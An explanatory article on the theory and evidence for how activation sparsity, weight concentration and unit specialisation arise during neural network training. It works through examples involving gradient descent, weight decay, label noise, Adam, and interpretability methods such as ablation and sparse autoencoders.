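# How sparse features and specialised circuits emerge during neural network training

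## What sparsity, specialisation and credit assignment mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples. It compares the network's output with the desired output and changes each weight slightly to reduce the difference. Small networks can read handwritten digits, and networks with billions of weights are the basis of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

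The people who build a neural network choose its general shape, data and training procedure, but its parts often develop separate functions that nobody assigned. In many trained networks, only a few units respond to any one input, most of the performance on a given task depends on a small share of the connections, and different units respond to different aspects of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers still only partly understand which parts of the training process produce which kinds of structure.

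### Neurons, layers and attention heads

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A neuron is silent if its activation is zero; otherwise it is active, or fires. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

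Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position. Each component computes a result from these vectors and adds it back to them, so the vectors act as a shared channel, which researchers call the residual stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a hidden layer of neurons that processes each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes three vectors for each position, called the query, key and value. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. Every transformer layer has several attention heads, which all have the same form and are interchangeable at the start of training.

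Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats this many times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

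$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $t$ counts the steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, which makes the gradient noisy (stochastic gradient descent).

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and some property corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the feature is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the direction were (1, 0), the first neuron alone would carry the feature. Researchers use the term more loosely than this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and circuit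 nodes among the things called features, and treats the ambiguity as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

The disagreement comes largely from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, whereas monosemantic neurons respond to one. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions for different features.

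A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph whose nodes are either features or components such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the paths along which information flows between them. One well-studied circuit consists of two attention heads. The first writes information about each token into the next position. The second, an induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given the sequence A B C A B, the pair predicts C.

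### Two kinds of sparsity, and specialisation

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of neurons is active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that only a small share of connections have nonzero weights, or are needed for a task. Specialisation means that different units or attention heads take on different functions. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a network has four inputs, each a positive number such as the brightness of a pixel, and four hidden ReLU neurons with biases of zero. Every neuron has a weight of 1 from the first input and 0 from the other three. Twelve of the sixteen weights are zero, so the weights are fairly sparse. But all four neurons fire on every input, so the network has no activation sparsity, and they all compute the same thing, so it has no specialisation.

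Rewiring the network so that each neuron has a weight of 1 from its own input and 0 from the others adds only specialisation. There are still four nonzero weights, and all four neurons still fire every time, but each now responds to a different pixel.

Replacing the twelve zeros with −1 makes the activations sparse. A neuron then fires only if its own pixel is brighter than the other three combined, which can be true of at most one pixel at a time. On the input (5, 1, 1, 1), the first neuron has an activation of 2 and the others are inactive; on (2, 2, 1, 1), all four are inactive. None of the weights is zero, and the negative weights keep the neurons inactive, so in this network the number of nonzero weights is a poor guide to how many neurons fire.

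The phrase "or needed for a task" in the definition of weight sparsity matters because gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. A trained network may have no zero weights and still perform a task nearly as well after someone deletes most of its weights.

### Credit assignment on one neuron

When an output is wrong, thousands or billions of weights may have contributed to the error. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each weight contributed, and so how to change it. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) attributes the name to Marvin Minsky, and *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) offers chess as the simplest analogy, in which a player who has lost wants to know which moves lost the game. The standard method in neural networks is backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight by passing errors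 backwards through the layers.

A single hidden neuron is enough to see how it works. Let the neuron have inputs $x_j$, incoming weights $w_j$, weighted sum $h$ (bias included) and activation $a = \max(0, h)$, and let an outgoing weight $v$ connect it to the network's only output $y$. The target is $y^*$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - y^*)^2$, so the output error is $e = y - y^*$. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along the path from the weight to the loss. Raising $w_j$ by a small amount raises $h$ by $x_j$ times that amount. The activation follows $h$ one for one if the neuron is active, and does not move if it is silent. The output changes by $v$ times the change in activation, and the loss by $e$ times the change in output. Gradient descent therefore makes the change

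$$\Delta w_j = -\eta \, e \, v \, \phi'(h) \, x_j,$$

where $\phi'(h)$, the slope of the ReLU, is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for a silent one. In words: output error times outgoing weight times input, and nothing at all when the neuron is silent. By the same reasoning the outgoing weight changes by $-\eta \, e \, a$, which is also zero for a silent neuron.

Two neurons, A and B, are side by side in a network. The biases are zero, the inputs are 2 and 1, the target is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1, so the error is −2.

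| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 0.5 and 1.0 | −1.0 and 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Activation | 2.0 | 0 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Change to incoming weights | +0.2 and +0.1 | 0 and 0 |
| Change to outgoing weight | +0.4 | 0 |

After the step, the output on this example is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, much closer to 3. The whole correction came from changes to neuron A's weights. Neuron B has the larger outgoing weight, and the same activation in B would have moved the output four times as far. But B was silent, so its weights did not change. On another input, such as 0 and 2, B has a weighted sum of 1 and takes part. A neuron that is silent on every training example gets no gradient, so it can become active again only through something else, such as a change in an earlier layer that alters its inputs.

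The table also shows that the change to an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, and the change to the outgoing weight is proportional to the activation, which the incoming weights determine. Growth in either the incoming or outgoing weights therefore speeds up growth in the other, so a neuron that starts slightly ahead can pull further ahead, at least while the error lasts.

The same formula applies in a deeper network. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) describes each weight change as the product of the incoming activity and an error passed back from the next layer through that layer's weights. A silent ReLU neuron also blocks this error, so on any one example errors pass back only through active neurons. Backpropagation needs the exact downstream weights because even the sign of the right change generally depends on them,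 as *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector* (2021) points out. Learning rules that avoid backpropagation need a substitute for this information. With ReLU, a silent neuron receives exactly zero update, but many recent language models use smoother functions, with which a nearly silent neuron still receives a small one.

### Five candidate causes

Simon and colleagues list everything that defines a training run: the architecture, the data, the task (expressed as a loss), and a learning rule with its starting weights and settings. Any structure in the finished network, including sparsity and specialisation, must come from these ingredients or their interaction. If the starting weights are counted separately from the learning rule, there are five possible sources.

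The first is the data. If a property is rare in the data, a neuron that detects it will rarely fire, and its sparse activations then only reflect how rare the property is. The second is the loss, including any penalties the designer adds. The most common penalty is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training; others penalise activity directly. The third is the architecture. A ReLU can output an exact zero, and a layer with several heads can divide work among them. The fourth is the starting weights, normally small random numbers. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical updates under the formula above and stay identical, so something has to make them differ, usually the random starting weights.

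The fifth candidate, the dynamics of gradient descent, is the least intuitive. Many settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well, and a training method may tend towards some of them. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Suppose a network multiplies its one input by $w_1 + w_2$, and the right answer is twice the input. The split (2, 0) is sparse and the split (1, 1) is not, but both fit the data with zero loss. Which split gradient descent reaches depends on its update rule and starting point. It changes both weights by the same amount at every step, which preserves the difference between them, so it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (1.5, 0) to (1.75, 0.25). Adding weight decay would change the result again, but shrinking weights does not necessarily make them sparse. The usual form penalises squared weights, so here it favours the even split, because 1² + 1² is less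 than 2² + 0².

The causes interact, even in this two-weight example. An experiment that varies one cause while holding the others fixed measures its effect only at those fixed values, and the effect may be different at other values.

### What ablation and sparse autoencoders measure

Ablation means removing or freezing a component to see what the network can no longer do. A researcher usually runs the network on an input, replaces the activation of one neuron, head or group with a reference value (zero, its average, or its value on an altered input), and measures how much performance falls. If the fall is large, the component was necessary for that behaviour. The reverse test replaces everything outside a proposed circuit, and if the behaviour survives, the circuit was sufficient. Barez and colleagues report that real circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that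 a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

The effect of removing a component depends on the input. In the two-neuron network before its update, setting neuron B to zero doesn't change the output for the input (2, 1), but it cuts the output for (0, 2) from 3 to 1. If two heads are redundant, removing either one may do little harm, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

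Ablation starts from components that someone has already picked out. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for features that do not line up with single neurons. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. If $h$ is now a vector of the model's activations, the autoencoder computes a much longer list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions. The standard training loss is

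$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once by adding up the sizes of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. Researchers then collect the texts on which a direction is strongest and try to name what they have in common.

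The autoencoder's designer imposes the sparsity of $z$. It differs from activation sparsity as defined above, because $z$ can be sparse even if every neuron in the model is active on every input. The method can show that a small number of directions account for most of an activation vector. These directions are not unique, since autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts can learn substantially different ones.

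### What a finished model cannot show

Both methods usually examine a network after training has ended. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this leaves out the explanation, because a model is a snapshot of a process and doesn't show why the process went as it did. They give an example of this misleading the field. Some neurons in image classifiers fire for only one class of object, and studying them seemed a promising way to understand how the classifiers work. But Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that this selectivity harms performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that it was left over from the start of training. The neurons were real and easy to interpret, but their presence did not mean that the task required them.

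Structure can appear even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. Another language model described what each direction responded to, and they scored each description by how well it predicted the tokens that activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control that fed the model random noise in place of consistent word vectors scored near chance. So a good part of the score may come from the text and the architecture, two of the five causes, rather than from learning.

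In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored lower. The directions from random networks also tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues object to the aggregate scores but accept that some features clearly come from learned computation.

Ablation has the same problem. Removing an induction head from a finished model can show that the model now depends on it, but as Barez and colleagues note, this does not establish that the head's formation gave the model its ability, let alone what made the head form. Establishing either requires intervening on training. For example, researchers can save checkpoints (copies of the weights partway through training), restart several runs from the same one, change a single factor such as the order of the data, and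 compare the resulting networks. The cost of such experiments rises steeply with model size, so controlled changes to the training data of realistic language models are rare. Barez and colleagues cite an exception by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and found that filtering could keep knowledge related to biological hazards out of a model.

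## Theory of why training concentrates weight on few components

In a simple enough network, researchers can calculate the effect of changing one part of training instead of training and comparing large models. To study sparsity, they mostly use the diagonal linear network. Like linear regression, it multiplies each input $x_i$ by an effective weight $b_i$ and adds up the results. But each effective weight is the product of two trained weights, $b_i = u_i v_i$, so every input has its own hidden unit with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and no ReLU.

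The second weight changes which solution training finds, though not what the network can compute. When there are fewer training examples than inputs, many settings of $b$ fit the data exactly. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, note that many gradient methods reach the same setting if they train $b$ directly. When each entry of $b$ is a product of two weights, the setting they reach depends on the size of the starting weights and on the noise in the gradient.

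### Growth in proportion to size

The easiest case to solve has two equal weights, so that $b = u^2$. Let $s = -\partial L/\partial b$ be the signal on $b$, the rate at which the loss would fall if $b$ rose. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It moves $u$ at the rate $-\partial L/\partial u$, which by the chain rule equals $2us$, and so

$$\frac{db}{dt} = 2u\,\frac{du}{dt} = 4u^2 s = 4bs .$$

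The effective weight grows at a rate proportional to its size, whereas a directly trained weight would follow $db/dt = s$ at any size. This is the same effect as the head start in the two-neuron example above, but over a whole training run.

If the signal stays constant, the solution is $b(t) = b(0)\,e^{4st}$. Suppose two effective weights both start at 0.0001, with signals 1 and 0.5. The first reaches 1 after growing by a factor of 10,000. The second has half the growth rate, so it has grown by the square root of that factor, 100, and is at 0.01. The ratio is 100 to 1. Directly trained weights would differ by about 2 to 1, the ratio of the signals. The smaller the start, the larger the gap:

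| Both weights start at | Second weight when the first reaches 1 | Ratio | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 to 1 | 4.6 |

With constant signals, however, the second weight's growth is only delayed. In the middle row, it would reach 1 after another 2.3 units of time. It stays small only if its signal disappears before then, which depends on the data.

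When a model is trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 0.5 and target 1, the training signals for its two weights are both proportional to the remaining error, and the first is always twice the second. If both weights start at 0.0001, the product network stops at about (0.995, 0.010), because the first weight then accounts for nearly all of the target and no error remains to drive the second. Training the weights directly from zero stops at (0.8, 0.4), which fits equally well.

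A different dataset has two examples, one with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, the other with inputs (0, 1) and target 0.5. The signals again start at about 1 and 0.5, and the first weight again grows first. But it doesn't affect the output on the second example, so the error there persists until the second weight has grown to 0.5. The network learns the two inputs one after the other and ends up using both. Proportional growth therefore sets the order in which weights grow, but the result is sparse only if the weights that grow first can fit the data by themselves.

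### The starting scale

The two factors need not be equal. For a general product $b = uv$, gradient flow gives $du/dt = vs$ and $dv/dt = us$. It follows that $u^2 - v^2$ never changes during training. If $\lambda$ is the size of that constant difference, then

$$\frac{db}{dt} = (u^2 + v^2)\,s = s\sqrt{4b^2 + \lambda^2} .$$

While $b$ is much smaller than $\lambda$, the square root is nearly constant and $b$ behaves like a directly trained weight. Once $b$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the rate is close to $2|b|s$, so $b$ again grows in proportion to its size.

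If $v$ starts at 0 and $u$ at 100, $\lambda$ is 10,000. For $b$ to reach 1, $v$ has to move by only 0.01 and $u$ hardly moves. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime. If $u$ starts at 0.01 instead, both factors have to grow to about 1, which is a hundredfold increase for $u$, and nearly all of that growth is proportional. They call this the rich regime.

Woodworth and colleagues worked out the end point in 2020, and Pesme and colleagues restate it for a version with $b_i = w_{i,+}^2 - w_{i,-}^2$, in which every trained weight starts at $\alpha$. If gradient flow reaches zero loss, it does so at the solution with the smallest value of

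$$\phi_\alpha(b) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_i \left[\, b_i \,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{b_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) - \sqrt{b_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}\,\right].$$

For very small $\alpha$ this is nearly proportional to $\sum |b_i|$, the L1 norm. For very large $\alpha$ it is, up to a constant, proportional to $\sum b_i^2$, the squared L2 norm. In the single-example case above, the solution (1, 0) has a smaller L1 norm than (0.8, 0.4), 1 against 1.2, but a larger squared L2 norm, 1 against 0.8.

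Training from a small starting value is slow because every gradient vanishes at zero. With two factors the delay is mild, and squaring the starting value only doubles it, as the last column of the table shows. With three equal factors, $b = u^3$ and the growth rate is $9b^{4/3}s$, which is far slower near zero, so the delay grows as an inverse power of the starting value.

These results assume infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to gradient descent with finite steps, with or without random batches and for any number of layers, and gives sufficient conditions on the step size. That assumption is therefore no longer the main weakness of this theory.

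The diagonal wiring is a bigger simplification, because it ties each product of weights to one input, so concentration has to appear as a few large weights. A full weight matrix doesn't have this restriction. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) cites a corresponding result for matrices, in which training from small initial weights leads towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). Such a matrix acts along few directions, but each direction can involve every neuron. The theory therefore supports concentration on a few features, meaning directions, better than concentration on a few neurons or connections.

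### Weight decay on factors becomes an L1 penalty on products

In the two-weight sum of the previous section, the squared penalty of weight decay favoured an even split over a sparse one. Products change the result. Since $(|u| - |v|)^2$ cannot be negative,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2) \;\ge\; |uv| = |b| ,$$

with equality when $|u| = |v|$. An effective weight of 6 costs 18.5 as 6 × 1 and 6.5 as 3 × 2, but only 6 when both factors are $\sqrt{6}$. Training can always rebalance the factors without changing the network's output, so in the end it pays $|b|$. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, cite a proof that the two problems, squared penalties on the factors and an L1 penalty on the product, have matching local minima.

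An L1 penalty can push weights all the way to zero because its pull does not weaken as they shrink. With equal factors and weight decay of strength $\alpha$ (which no longer denotes the starting scale), the growth equation becomes $db/dt = 2b(s - \alpha)$ for positive $b$, so weight decay subtracts a constant from the growth rate. Any effective weight whose signal stays below $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially, however large it was at the start. This route to sparsity therefore does not need a small starting scale.

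The same algebra applies to a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$ (bias included) and outgoing weight $v$. Doubling $w$ and halving $v$ leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, and the smallest L2 penalty achievable by such rescaling is proportional to $\|w\|\,|v|$, where $\|w\|$ is the L2 norm, or ordinary length, of $w$. Summed across neurons, this acts like an L1 penalty and can remove whole neurons, but it does not push individual incoming weights to zero because $\|w\|$ is an L2 norm. In some arithmetic experiments, weight decay removes a whole memorising circuit, which is consistent with removal by component.

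### Noise in the gradient

In a product network, the gradient for $u$ contains a factor of $v$, or of $u$ itself in the squared version. The noise from the random batches of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is therefore also proportional to the weight, and this noise shrinks weights on average. If it alternately multiplies a weight by 1.1 and 0.9, each pair of steps leaves 99% of the weight, and 200 pairs leave about 13%. The signal pulls useful weights back up, while useless weights keep shrinking.

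Pesme and colleagues tested this on sparse regression. They drew 40 training examples with 100 random inputs each and generated the targets from only 5 of the inputs. From the same starting scale, SGD reached solutions with lower error on new data than gradient descent on the full dataset. They also proved, for a continuous-time model of SGD, that the noisy process ends where noiseless gradient flow would have ended from a smaller starting scale:

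$$\alpha_\infty = \alpha \exp\!\left(-2\gamma\, h \int_0^\infty L\,dt\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $h$ the mean square of the input in question. The integral adds up the loss over the whole run, so a run whose loss falls slowly ends with a sparser solution. In a direct check they computed $\alpha_\infty$ from one SGD run and restarted full-batch gradient descent from it, and the two runs converged to nearly the same point.

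Ordinary SGD noise fades as the errors go to zero. To keep it going, researchers add a fresh random number to the target at every step, which they call label noise. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that SGD with label noise recovers the true sparse weights in the squared model, even from a large starting scale. Noise of equal size on every weight doesn't have this effect, and in their analysis the process never settles into a stable distribution. The benefit therefore comes from noise that grows with the weight, not from randomness alone. The proof needs a special schedule of step sizes and a very high noise level that grows at least with the square of the number of inputs. They also trained VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved its error by around 15%, against around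 2% for equal-sized noise, but they measured only accuracy in this experiment, not sparsity.

Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, obtained a sharper result at moderate noise. The Lasso is a standard statistical method that fits a regression with an L1 penalty. In their continuous-time model of the squared network,

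$$d \log b_i = (s_i - \delta h_i)\,dt + \text{noise},$$

where $s_i$ is the signal from the squared error and $\delta$ rises with the step size and with the variance of the label noise. As with weight decay, something is subtracted from the growth rate, here $\delta h_i$. They proved that weights outside the true sparse solution shrink to zero exponentially fast, provided that the true weights are non-negative, the data satisfy a condition on how the inputs overlap, and the noise is low enough. Above a higher threshold the noise drives every weight to zero, useful ones included. In an experiment with 40 examples, 100 inputs and 4 true nonzeros, gradient descent and plain SGD both missed the sparse solution, and adding label noise to either recovered it to within about 0.0016.

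Different causes can also lead to different sparse solutions. For the single example with inputs 1 and 0.5, a small start led to (1, 0). Label noise weights each $|b_i|$ by the square of its input, so the penalty is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0, 2), and the Lasso solution is (0, 2). This conflict does not arise if all inputs have the same average size, as in the experiments above.

### Large step sizes

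Few people train with deliberate label noise, but Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that a large step size has a similar effect. When steps are too long for the weights to settle at the bottom of a valley in the loss, the weights bounce between its sides and the training loss levels off well above zero. The remaining errors keep the SGD updates noisy. The experimenter later cuts the step size, and the network then fits the data.

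Two parts of this argument are theorems. The first is that SGD is exactly full-batch gradient descent with a particular label noise, whose variance is proportional to the current loss. The second is that, in a network with a single squared weight and for a certain range of step sizes, the loss stays between two positive bounds while the weight jumps back and forth across the optimum. The rest is conjecture, namely that SGD on a loss plateau behaves like gradient descent with constant label noise, and that in any network this noise shrinks the gradients of the outputs with respect to each weight.

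The conjecture predicts activation sparsity in a layer of ReLU neurons. A training example contributes a gradient, and hence noise, to a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on that example, so neurons that fire on more examples receive more noise. If training drifts towards weight settings with less noise, each neuron should end up active on as few training examples as the data allow.

Andriushchenko and colleagues first checked this on small networks. They trained 100 ReLU neurons on 12 points of a one-dimensional curve, and a longer plateau gave a fitted curve with fewer bends. The fitted curve became simpler because activations, not weights, went to zero. They then trained DenseNet-100, a deep image classifier, on three standard image datasets with no weight decay, varying only the size and schedule of the steps. They measured the average share of activations in a layer that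 were distinct and nonzero, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the end of the network, this share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. Two ResNets, another family of image classifiers, gave similar results.

The experimenters set the step size, so these runs are good evidence that it affects the measured sparsity. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The measure falls both when neurons stop firing and when they become copies of each other, so it doesn't only track how many neurons fire. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower error on natural images or merely accompany it.

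### Adam and other current optimisers

Most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which complicates the theory above. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with strong and weak gradients take steps of similar length. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient.

In the opening example, sign descent removes the advantage of the stronger signal. Both values of $u$ start at 0.01, rise at the same speed and reach 1 together. On the single training example with inputs 1 and 0.5, both effective weights end at two-thirds, a more even split than direct gradient descent gives. *HORST* (2026) reports a similar result for directly trained weights, on a classification task with two informative inputs and many irrelevant ones. Adam gave nearly every input a weight of about the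 same size. A version of Adam with multiplicative updates, which again change weights in proportion to their size, concentrated weight on the two informative inputs. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a related contrast in nonlinear networks. On data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, gradient descent learned a straight decision boundary, while Adam used more features and came closer to the best possible boundary, which has several straight pieces. Its proof covers sign descent, which is Adam without momentum.

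AdamW also weakens the L1 effect of weight decay, because it applies the decay separately instead of adding it to the gradient before rescaling. Jacobs and colleagues analysed this using sign descent. When two equal factors have a positive product $b$ and a positive signal, sign descent raises $b$ at a rate of $2\sqrt{b}$ and separate decay lowers it at a rate of $2\alpha b$. The ratio of decay to growth is therefore $\alpha\sqrt{b}$, which approaches zero as $b$ does. The corresponding penalty is $|b|^{3/2}$ instead of $|b|$, and it approaches L1 only as the number of factors goes to infinity. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with each weight written as a product, AdamW made the weights sparser only with very deep products and strong decay, as the theory predicts.

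After the network has fitted the data, however, Adam can favour sparsity more strongly than SGD. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, studied the long phase in which label noise moves the weights among solutions with nearly zero loss. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. SGD drifts towards solutions where the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$ is small, and Adam towards those where the sum of their square roots is small. In a diagonal network the relevant entries are proportional to $u_i^2$, so with inputs of equal size SGD in effect minimises $\sum |b_i|$ and Adam minimises $\sum \sqrt{|b_i|}$. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give $\sum |b_i| = 1$, but $\sum \sqrt{|b_i|}$ is 1 for the first and about 1.41 for the second, so Adam favours the first. In their sparse-regression experiments, Adam recovered the true weights from fewer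 examples than SGD.

This theorem assumes a small step size, no weight decay and a particular setting of Adam's averaging, and it does not cover how the network first reaches low loss. Adam's advantage also depends on the problem. In deep matrix factorisation, where the simple solution has few directions rather than few nonzero weights, Adam did no better than SGD. Li and colleagues think this is probably because Adam's preference is tied to individual weights and does not favour matrices of low rank.

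## Theory of why units and attention heads take on different roles

In a diagonal linear network, each hidden unit receives a single input, so the wiring fixes each unit's role before training. In an ordinary hidden layer, every unit receives every input, so any unit could take any role. Attention heads in the same layer are interchangeable in the same way. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, and training breaks this symmetry when units specialise.

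### When a small difference grows

Take two units of the same form. Their weights have an average, and the two units lie at equal distances $\delta$ on either side of it. Swapping the units turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$ and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is symmetric about $\delta = 0$. Its slope there is zero, which is why identical units stay identical. For a small difference along one direction, gradient flow gives

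$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = c\,\delta, \qquad \delta(t) = \delta(0)\,e^{ct},$$

where $-c$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the loss curves upwards, $c$ is negative and the units drift together until they are copies. If it curves downwards, $c$ is positive and the difference grows exponentially.

The random starting weights or the noise from small batches supply the initial difference, so specialisation requires some randomness. The data, the loss and the architecture determine $c$, which can change as the average moves. Near the symmetric point, whether the units separate depends on $c$, and the randomness affects only how long they take to separate and which unit gets which role.

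### Learning one mode at a time

The simplest network with interchangeable hidden units is a linear one, which multiplies its input by two full weight matrices in turn and has no ReLU. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives equations for how such a network learns. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli applied these equations to a network that learns the properties of living things. One of their datasets has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) with properties such as being able to move or having petals. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its strength $s$ measures how much of the data it accounts for. The mode that separates animals from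 plants is stronger than those that separate bird from fish or flower from tree.

Let $a$ be the size of a mode in the function that the network currently computes. If the weights start small and random, the learning rate is small and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, each mode grows independently:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2a(s-a)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. This is growth in proportion to size, as in the diagonal network, with the remaining error $s - a$ as the signal. A mode reaches half its final size at

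$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a(0)} - 1\right).$$

| Strength of mode | Half size, from 0.001 | Half size, from 0.000001 | Half size with a single weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90τ | 3.63τ | 0.69τ |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 6.91τ | 0.69τ |

In the first column of times, the weaker mode has reached only 4% of its final size when the stronger one is half learned. A network with a single weight matrix learns both modes over the same period, although the stronger one is larger throughout. The modes are therefore learned in separate stages only if they differ in strength and the network has a second layer of weights. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple structure first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers use the mean and covariance of each class before subtler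 statistics.

Saxe and colleagues show that the solution determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation, so a mode need not correspond to a single unit. With two modes and two hidden units, each unit may carry one mode, or one unit may carry the sum of the two modes and the other their difference, both suitably scaled. The two networks compute the same function and have the same learning curves. The equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* include a competitive term that pushes different modes towards perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, but those directions need not line up with individual units. The linear theory explains why features arrive one after another, but not which units carry them. A ReLU removes most of this rotational freedom because it acts on each unit separately.

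### From saddle to saddle

Suppose the data contain only the two modes in the table, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum (s-a)^2$. The loss starts near 2.5, falls to 0.5 once the network has learned only the stronger mode, and reaches zero once it has learned both. If each $a$ starts at one millionth, the stronger mode is 99.6% complete at 5τ and the weaker one about 2%, so the loss has almost stopped falling even though training is far from finished.

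The network is then close to a saddle, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the weights move slowly. The unlearned mode keeps growing in proportion to its size, and once it is large enough the network leaves quickly and approaches the next saddle or a minimum. The loss plateaus while the network is near a saddle and drops suddenly when it moves away.

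Much less has been proved about deep ReLU networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the first saddle, where all weights are zero. They proved that, along the direction in which a network without biases escapes this point fastest, the weight matrices of the later layers are close to rank one, so all neurons in such a layer have nearly the same incoming weights, up to scaling. In layer $\ell$, the squared singular values other than the largest make up a share of the total that is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The theorem does not cover the first few layers, and the later ones act almost as if they had no ReLU.

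Bantzis and colleagues confirmed the exception for early layers with a three-layer example that has eight points on a circle and alternating targets. The best rank-one direction has an escape speed of about 0.414, while a direction with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5. In their simulations, wider networks found the faster direction more often. They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After the first drop in the loss, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second one appeared towards the end of training.

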